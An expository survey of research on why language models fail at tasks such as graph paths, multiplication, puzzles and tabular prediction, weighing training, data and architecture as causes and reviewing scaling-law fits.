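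With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved every task up to the largest size except binary addition, bracket matching and one task that combines three lookups. Its scores on these tasks may understate its ability. On addition, between 3% and 25% of its answers, depending on the format, ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong. Bracket matching required an unusual answer format, which lists every legal next symbol after each bracket.

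### A path that next-token training misses

Language models usually learn to predict the next token with teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task on which this training fails. The task uses a graph with several arms that start from one central point, such as 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6. The model receives all the edges in random order and has to write the path from 4 to 7, which is 4, 8, 2, 7.

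Only the first step, from 4 to 8, is difficult. After that, each point has a single outward edge, so the model can look up the next point without using the path's endpoint. Teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous point, which makes these lookups easy to learn. Once the model has learned them, only the first step's token in each answer still provides a training signal for tracing the arm back from 7.

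All the networks learned the lookups but guessed the first step, so with d arms they were right about 1/d of the time. This held for small transformers, for a pretrained GPT-2 and for Mamba, a design without attention. All of them fitted their 200,000 training examples perfectly. When started on a random arm, a network nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the target.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest why the first step is so hard to learn by itself. Tracing an arm back takes several successive operations, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer useless. With ten candidates for each of five operations, only one of 100,000 combinations works, and training gets no signal about which of the others are close. This assumes that training has to search among whole combinations, which real networks may not do.

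Changing the training removes the problem. If the model has to write the path backwards, every step is a simple lookup, and even small networks learn it. Hiding the correct earlier points during training, so that the model can't rely on them, also helps in some settings. Frydenlund (2024) proved in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* that transformers can express the original task, although none of 11 training runs succeeded in the original format, with anywhere from two to five arms.

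In the same experiments, success depended heavily on the format. When the edges of each arm were kept together in order and the question came after the graph, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms but only one did with five. When the question came before the graph, all 11 succeeded in both cases. Moving the question did not help when the edges were shuffled.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token training. Frydenlund, who also wrote the expressivity proof, narrows this explanation in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). The experiments kept next-token training but had each question name a random point on the arm instead of always the last one. Networks then learned the original task on small graphs. Targets near the centre are easier versions of the same problem, and the network can build up from them. Training on branching trees also helped, as did replacing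 some of the revealed points with random ones.

Another team had tried the varied questions and reported failure. Frydenlund returned to the original setup, with a fixed training set and the question at the end, and only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A few failed runs would have looked like proof that the method doesn't work. But none of the repairs kept working as the graphs grew, so they show that next-token training can learn the task on small graphs, not that it learns to search large ones.

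Two papers change the training objective. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the model predicts several future tokens at once during training and then writes its answer in the normal way. It learns to solve the graph backwards from the end. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms for models that fill in blanks in any order. But their training was unstable, and a model that did not learn the backward route early could end up guessing.

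### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers can use a compiler to separate what a transformer can express from what it learns in training. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language whose compiler turns programs into transformer parameters. The transformers repeat the same layer, so programs can contain loops. The paper compares these compiled transformers with trained ones of a similar design.

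For PARITY, they wrote two kinds of program:

- Sum and modulo: one attention head counts the ones, and the feed-forward network looks up whether the count is odd. This takes one layer.
- Sequential: each layer carries the running answer one position further to the right. This takes n − 1 layers for n bits. One version finds the neighbouring position with absolute encodings and another with relative ones.

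The compiled networks were right on every test string. The team then trained networks in the usual way on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The trained networks could handle some of the longer strings, but not those with more ones than any training string. The sum-and-modulo program behaves the same way if its lookup table covers only the counts in the training data. It can then handle a 30-bit string with 12 ones, but not one with 25.

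Training therefore seems to have produced a table of counts, although the architecture could also have implemented the sequential program, which would have generalized further. The sequential program has 7 rules, compared with 31 for the sum-and-modulo program restricted to the training data, but the solution found in training needs fewer layers. If training favours simple solutions, the simplest solution in this sense is not the one with the fewest rules.

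To see whether a better training signal would help, Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention part of a network and trained the feed-forward part to reproduce every intermediate value of a program. With the sequential program and relative positions, the network generalized to all the lengths they tested. With the same kind of signal but absolute positions, it failed beyond 20 bits because training had never covered the later positions. Since compiling the attention part helped the network a lot, the experiment does not show that a network could learn the whole program from such a signal.

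These networks could evidently learn PARITY on short strings, whereas those of Altabaa and colleagues failed at 8 bits. The two teams used different designs, data and training schedules, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. But the success on short strings rules out the claim that networks can't learn PARITY at any length through ordinary training.

The team found a similar gap on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". Their compiled program got every example right. It still passed the hardest tests after they removed every part that the training data did not require, so the training data contained enough information to determine the rules. Networks trained in the usual way generalized poorly, including some with 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers.

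### Multiplication

Multiplication has produced evidence of every kind, and people often use it as an example of what language models can't do. To multiply two numbers, number their digits from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product comes from all pairs of digits whose positions add up to k:

s_k = a_0 b_k + a_1 b_(k−1) + … + a_k b_0

The multiplication algorithm adds the carry from the previous column to each column's sum, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, the column sums from right to left are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and 1 × 3 = 3. The digits written are therefore 8, then 0 with a carry of 1, then 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

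Multiplication amounts to adding many numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do in a fixed depth. It is therefore in TC0, so the circuit bounds don't rule out a transformer that multiplies numbers of every length in a single pass, but they don't prove that one exists either.

Finished models did poorly in early tests of multiplication. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. They also trained GPT-3 further on multiplication, and it did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, concluded in 2023 that no amount of data would help.

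The test scores come from two models used in one way, and the training results show a failure to generalize to longer numbers under one procedure. But Marcus's conclusion covers every possible set of training data, so one successful training procedure is enough to refute it.

In 2023 and 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues developed a training procedure called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples include all the intermediate steps. Each later stage removes a few more steps, until only the question and the answer remain. The model has to do the missing steps internally, and by the end it answers directly.

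Bai, Pres and colleagues used this method in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) to find out why ordinary training fails. They trained small transformers from scratch on the products of 80,800 pairs of four-digit numbers, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible pairs. The table shows how often the models got the whole product right on new pairs.

| Training signal | Layers | Whole product right |
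|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2 | under 1% |
| Answer only | 12 | about 1% |
| Answer, with written steps that gradually disappear | 2 | 100% |
| Answer, plus the running total for each column | 2 | 99% |

None of these networks writes out intermediate steps when tested, so the two-layer design can multiply four-digit numbers in the forward passes that produce the answer, at least for almost all inputs. There were no errors on 1,000 test pairs, so the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. The network trained on answers alone was also wrong on about 99% of its own training examples, which rules out overfitting. Since the same design succeeds with other training, the failure comes from optimization rather than the architecture.

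The network quickly learned the product's two lowest digits and its highest digit, and later the third lowest, but it never learned the four in between. The lowest digit depends on one pair of input digits, whereas the fourth lowest depends on ten. The network got about 81% of individual digits right, but a product is correct only if all its digits are.

In the network that learned from disappearing steps, the heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at various positions in the text. The second layer then collects the products it needs for the next digit. The extra signal in the last row of the table works without written steps. It trains two heads in the second layer to give the total for each column, including the carry, a total that the ordinary network does not compute.

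Bai and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone leads to a local optimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Their evidence fits this, but a long flat stretch in the loss would look much the same. They stopped training after 60 passes through the data. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after further training on multiplication, so a larger model trained on different data can do much better than their 12-layer network.

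Marcus's claim is therefore wrong as it stands, because training data that include the intermediate steps do help. There is some support for a narrower claim, that small networks trained only on answers can get stuck and that more examples of the same kind may not help. That is a limit of the training procedure and does not show that transformers cannot multiply.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is difficult to learn because the numbers are written in a single line. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters that repeats a local rule is enough. This is a good argument about the task but weaker evidence about transformers, because the experiment changes the architecture as well as the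 layout.

The newest theoretical result is in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (Baliga and Kim, 2026), which studies transformers whose heads can each read only a fixed number of positions. Baliga and Kim prove that, to multiply two numbers, such a model must write a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the numbers' length. With fewer, its chance of writing the exact product of two random numbers shrinks exponentially. They also construct a model with one layer and one head that needs only this many tokens, up to a constant factor.

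The theorem guarantees only a tiny minimum number of intermediate tokens. It applies to a model with one layer and one head that reads a single position, and it covers numbers of N bits, with N above 8,192, and up to N/4,096 intermediate tokens. For numbers of 10,000 bits, or about 3,000 decimal digits, it shows that a model with at most two such tokens is right at most 3.4% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover four-digit numbers. It also doesn't cover ordinary softmax attention, which can read every position at once, so it can't explain the failures of GPT-4 or of the networks that Bai and colleagues trained.

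By October 2025, according to Bai and colleagues, some commercial models could multiply multi-digit numbers correctly, though perhaps by calling a calculator or running code. A correct answer obtained that way shows that the system can multiply, but not whether the model could do so alone in a single pass. The model may also reason in text, in which case the length of its working matters. When GPT-5 added long binary numbers in tests by Altabaa and colleagues, it ran out of tokens most often at intermediate sizes, so its accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew.

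## Tests of finished language models

In the experiments above, researchers could change a network's training and run it again. People who test a finished commercial model can usually only send it prompts and score the answers. If the model fails, there are many possible causes:

- The prompt is unclear, or it asks for something harder than the scorer checks.
- The token budget is too small for the answer.
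- The scoring rejects correct answers or includes tasks that have no answer.
- The model lacks a tool, such as a code interpreter, that it would have in normal use.
- The training data contain too few examples of the task.
- The training procedure does not find a good solution, even with suitable data.
- The architecture has no parameter setting that solves the task.

Testers can vary the prompt, budget, scoring and tools, but separating the effects of data, training and architecture requires training other models. Outsiders often don't even know a closed model's architecture. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes that the developers of GPT-4o and Claude have not officially disclosed the models' dimensions. Its rough calculation for GPT-4o uses the number and size of attention heads in GPT-3, a model from 2020.

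Test results also go out of date. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) dates the discussion to early August 2026 and expects the models' abilities to keep changing rapidly. A claim about a trained model should therefore name the exact version.

### Apple's puzzle tests

A team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

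- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
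- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The team analyzed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move.

On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. They mostly failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and at River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves). Near the size at which their accuracy reached zero, they wrote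 less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning, but their tests show only that particular models failed when used in one way.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some answers could not fit in the token budget. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write.

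| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

A score of zero on 15 disks is therefore uninformative, because no model could have written out the answer. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the answer takes up only 4% of the budget. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests the models deliberately cut long answers short, as some of their outputs stated.

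In a later version of the paper, the Apple team dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that most errors come early. The first wrong move typically comes around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that cuts its answer short to save space should produce a short list of legal moves, so the early errors are good evidence against this explanation.

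Lawsen's second objection was that River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study counted these cases as failures. The Apple team later removed them but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, reports that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large require a boat that holds at least four people, which makes them easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, so nobody is ever apart from their own agent. With 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues also warn against comparing different puzzles by length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five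 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the 11-move River Crossing. They suggest that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which would make the failure a limit of the training data.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although there were only a few trials. The Apple team replies that such programs are probably in the training data and that using tools would not test a model's own reasoning. Both points can be right, since writing a program and carrying out its steps are different tasks. The models failed even when the prompt contained the algorithm, so they seem to have trouble carrying it out.

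The sampling method also affected the results. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with random sampling but none when it always picked the most likely token. In Blocks World, the same change made performance collapse at 4 blocks instead of 30. The model's parameters were the same under both methods, so the point of collapse depends on how people use the model.

Later papers disagree about the cause. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) relabelled the disks at random, so that models could not recite a memorized solution, and found the same collapse. The accuracy curve matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce, which the paper takes as evidence against a failure of reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine puzzles and attributes the collapse to a limited capacity to track the puzzle's state.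 A falling accuracy curve alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write both the move and the resulting position at every step, so the tester can see whether the model chose a wrong move or chose the right one and updated the position incorrectly.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and called it separately for each move. In each call, the model received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. A program then passed the new position to the next call.

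The program also corrected errors by voting. It kept requesting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.999, roughly the model's accuracy on a single step, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. It would have a 35% chance of making none with k = 2, and a 99.9% chance with k = 3, which the team used. These probabilities assume that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two separate runs had no errors in common, but in the full run one step took 18 rounds of voting, so a few steps were much harder than the rest.

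The result shows that a system built on such a model can execute a very long procedure exactly. It does not refute Apple's finding, which concerns a model that writes the whole solution in one response. It also leaves open whether the model could devise a strategy, because the prompt supplied one.

The result narrows down the cause of the collapse. A small model with fixed parameters could handle every step, and its error rate per step hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Meyerson and colleagues attribute the collapse to the growing text that a model has to work with when it writes a long solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had already tested having models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages and found little benefit. That earlier result alone would have made the failure look much more basic than it was.

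### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo and colleagues argue that the transformer architecture limits how well models can track an exact state through many steps. In their main task, the model sorts a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the list after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the fewest swaps that solve it. Across twelve models, accuracy dropped below 50% at depths between 19 and 31, which they call the deterministic horizon. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models got 17% to 42% right by reasoning in text, compared with 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver.

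The argument for an architectural cause rests largely on one fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues argue that further training on solutions of the ideal length should raise accuracy by at least 5 percentage points if models merely reason at the wrong length, but by less than 3 if the architecture is the limit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, and its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose from 18.4% to 19.3%.

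| Depth | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 6.2 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 3.7 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 0.4 |
| over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 |

The gain was thus below 3 points only on the deeper puzzles. The 5-point threshold for the rival explanation is the team's own estimate, as the paper acknowledges. A small gain could also have several causes that have nothing to do with the architecture:

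- Too little training. The experiment used one model and 5,000 examples. The paper itself states that larger models and datasets are needed to separate a limit of capacity from a limit of data.
- An unsuitable training method. Other learning rates, reinforcement learning, or solutions that always follow the same sorting rule might work better. It also matters whether the model learned to solve its own training examples.
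- The token cap. Visible answers could have at most 8,192 tokens, and the team did not record how often models reached this limit. In a sample of 2,880 failed answers, only 12 broke off because of the cap or a timeout, so this is probably a minor factor.
- Model size. Among four open models, the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the vectors' length, but a formula based on the number of parameters fits equally well.
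- Reasoning strategy. The model with the highest horizon was o3-mini, ahead of the larger o3. The paper attributes this to o3-mini's reasoning strategies, which architecture alone would not predict.
- The prompt. The paper notes that its estimates are sensitive to the wording and to any examples in the prompt.

The paper's theory does not supply the missing evidence. Under that theory, one attention layer in a model with GPT-3's heads could read at most about 18,425 bits, while an arrangement of 16 items takes only 44.3 bits. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that total capacity is not the limit. They propose that attention spreads out more as the text gets longer, which makes errors more likely at each step. But the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that their model needs, and they did not measure the proposed source of the rest.

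A more direct reason to doubt an architectural ceiling at around 30 steps is that a model can solve these puzzles by repeating one simple rule. It can look at the last list it wrote, find two neighbours in the wrong order and swap them. Every such swap is part of a shortest solution. Step 60 requires the same computation as step 2, using only the target and the latest list. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about finite automata shows that an idealized transformer can track a state like this for any number of steps. An architectural ceiling would mean that no parameter setting of a real transformer can keep applying this rule, and the fine-tuning experiment is far from showing that.

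Guo (2026) goes further in a doctoral thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon*, and claims to prove that training cannot move the ceiling, whatever the number of examples or the loss function. This is a claim about expressivity. If this proof and Merrill and Sabharwal's are both correct, they must make different assumptions about transformers, and one would have to check which assumptions real models satisfy.

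### Why a language model fails at tables

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) is a more cautious study of a common statistical task, predicting a category (such as whether a patient has a disease) from a table of numbers. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled rows and asked it to label new ones, without tools or further training. On 11 datasets, simple methods such as copying the label of the most similar row did much better than Claude.

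The researchers first checked whether Claude had memorized any of the datasets. They removed every row of one category from the examples, so that a method that learned only from the prompt could never predict that category. Claude still labelled rows from the missing category almost perfectly in two famous datasets, one on breast cancer and one on iris flowers. The main analyses excluded datasets that Claude had evidently memorized.

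They then tested five explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The categories overlap | Move them apart | Claude improved the least of all the methods |
| The model cannot follow columns in plain text | Add a column containing the answer | Claude found and copied it, even among 60 columns |
| Long numbers confuse the model | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
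| There are too many rows to label at once | Split them into smaller batches | No improvement |
| There are too many columns | Change the number of columns | Accuracy fell as columns were added |

The last test used random weighted sums of the original columns in place of the columns themselves. Another version started with points in two dimensions and spread the same information over as many as 64 columns. As the number of columns grew, eight standard methods did as well or better, but Claude did worse. With 16 or more columns, Claude was no better on most of the 11 datasets than always guessing the most common category.

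With two columns, Claude's predictions matched those of a standard distance-based method on 91.6% of points. With more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods matched more than 64.8% of its predictions, and adding random guesses to these methods hardly improved the match. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that the number of columns causes the failure but do not claim to know how. They limit their conclusions to the models they tested, used without tools.

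Transformers in general are unlikely to be the problem. Garnelo and Czarnecki note that models built for tables, such as TabPFN, excel at tasks of this kind. TabPFN is a transformer that learns from the labelled rows in its input, as Claude had to do. Its design differs somewhat from a language model's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, but attention can evidently combine many columns.

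### The reversal curse

Some failures of finished models have led researchers to experiment on training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues further trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts of the form "A is B", for example that a certain person composed a certain piece. Given the person, the models could name the piece. But when asked who composed the piece, they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

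A simple explanation is that next-token training on a sentence that names the composer first rewards the model for predicting the piece from the composer, but not the composer from the piece. Models can usually reverse the statement when both names are in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in how training stores facts in the parameters.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on normal text and on copies with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. Ouail Kitouni and colleagues changed the training objective in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) so that models learned to predict tokens in many orders, which also helped considerably. The reversal curse is therefore a limit of ordinary left-to-right training on facts that appear in only one direction. Data that state the facts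 in both directions can remove it without changing the architecture.

### Getting more from the same model

Elicitation can greatly raise a model's score without further training. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of logic puzzles when it had to answer directly. When it could check its work and try again, it solved 30% of a smaller set of 30 puzzles, none of which it had solved directly. With extended thinking, checking and retrying raised its score by only about 5 points, from 28.6% to 33.3% on 84 puzzles. Extended thinking and repeated checking seem to provide much of the same benefit on these puzzles.

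Tools can have an even larger effect. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave leading models problems about deep logic circuits. The models got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could run code they wrote. The higher score measures the model and the tool together, as it does when a model multiplies by calling a calculator.

A model may also have the relevant information but not use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that can answer questions about what other people believe but don't act accordingly. They may lack the ability to reason about beliefs, fail to use it without a reminder, or represent the beliefs internally without using them to choose actions. Prompting a model to reason about others' beliefs before it acts improves its behaviour, which supports the second explanation. The book proposes a stricter test, which is to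 change the model's internal representation of a belief during a cooperative card game and see whether its moves change.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems and then adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether this teaches a model anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of solutions the original models could already produce and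 did not add new ones.

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, a model has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving a problem at least once. A success rate of 1% gives a 92% chance in 256 attempts. But this measure also counts lucky guesses. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues raised a related objection in 2025. When they counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their advantage at high k.

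In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks. On some tasks, the original model failed at every attempt while the trained one succeeded. This suggests that results from short training runs on mathematics and code may understate what reinforcement learning can add.

The Apple study also compared models by pass@k, giving both members of each pair the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, models with and without extended reasoning reached similar scores. The reasoning models scored higher on AIME 2024, led by more on AIME 2025, and also did better on medium-sized puzzles, where a lucky guess is practically impossible. These results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking is one model used in two ways, and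 Shojaee and colleagues warn that some models may have seen the older contest problems in training.

The dispute depends partly on how often a model must succeed to count as already having an ability. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so under plain random sampling any model would eventually produce any correct solution that fits its output limit. If any nonzero success rate counted, no training could add an ability. It is more useful to compare models over a fixed, realistic number of attempts. If training raises the success rate from one in a billion to 90%, it has added an ability for every practical purpose. Even if training only raises the rate from 5% to 90%, the original model's low score was a poor guide to what its architecture could achieve with further training.

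### Checks before blaming the training or the architecture

A few checks can establish that the model itself fails at the task, and that the test is not at fault:

1. Confirm that every problem has a solution and that the answer fits in the token budget, with room for reasoning.
2. Read a sample of failed answers, and count wrong steps, early stops and formatting errors separately.
3. Vary the prompt, the reasoning budget, the sampling method and the number of attempts. Test with and without tools, and report the two results separately.
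4. Include a control task with the same format and length but without the suspected difficulty, like the table with the answer in one column.

To attribute the failure to the training procedure, researchers have to train models themselves:

5. Repeat the training with several random starts and report how many runs fail.
6. Check whether the model gets its own training examples right, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication.
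7. Change one part of the training at a time, such as the amount of data, the order of the tokens, the objective or the supervision of intermediate steps. A change that fixes the failure rules out the architecture as its cause.

Evidence about the architecture has to cover other ways of setting its parameters:

8. Try to build or compile a solution by hand. A working one rules out an architectural limit at the sizes it covers.
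9. Train a different architecture on the same data with comparable effort. If only the new design succeeds, the old one is at a disadvantage under that training, though it may still be able to express the task.
10. Look for a proof that no parameter setting works, and check that its assumptions match the real model's size, numerical precision, input length and number of written steps.

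## Measurements of how performance changes with scale

Researchers train many models of different sizes with the same design, data source and optimizer, then fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. The curve usually describes the loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of some text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0 would be perfect prediction. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to always choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 is about 7.

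### The Chinchilla curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants chosen to match the data. They interpret E as the unpredictability of text, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited number of tokens and training steps. This is roughly Bottou and Bousquet's split of error, with estimation and optimization merged.

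The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

This is already an extrapolation, because Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the curve and was trained on nearly three times as much data.

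The measurements alone don't establish the interpretation of the three terms. None of the 400 runs trained a transformer perfectly, so nobody measured the best possible loss at any size. If the training recipe wasted a share of every model's parameters, the resulting loss would appear in the fit as an effect of size. E would include the loss from any useful function that models trained with this recipe could never learn, however large N and D became, as well as the loss from the unpredictability of text.

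### Why a fitted floor is not a proved limit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the same formula. The table gives each fit's terms for a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Constants | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
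| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

In the original fit, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 noticeably changed the predictions, and the fitting program stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the old floor is about four standard errors below it.

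The predictions for Chinchilla differ by at most 0.05, but the floors differ by more than twice as much. For a model with 12 times Chinchilla's parameters and 12 times its data, the original constants, before rounding, predict a loss of 1.80, which is lower than the new fit allows for a model of any size. Both floors are extrapolations, not proven limits. E is the value of the curve at infinite N and D, where nobody can take a measurement, so it depends on the assumption that the formula holds that far.

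Predictions for larger runs remain uncertain even when scaling curves are fitted better. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for other curves that match the data at least as well as the standard procedure's result. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss then differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but predicts larger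 runs less accurately the further they are from that data.

The formula is more dependable for dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens than for estimating the floor, E. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and E is a constant, so it doesn't affect which N and D minimize the loss for a given budget. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to the budget raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are nearly equal in practice, so the ratio hardly changes. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used and with the model they built, Chinchilla. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same amount of computation but with four times as many parameters and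 far fewer tokens.

### Sudden jumps

We can forecast a model's loss well and still not know which tasks it will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. If such abilities appear without warning, a small model's failure at a task is poor evidence that a larger model of the same design will also fail.

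Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric creates most of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one token right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
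|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

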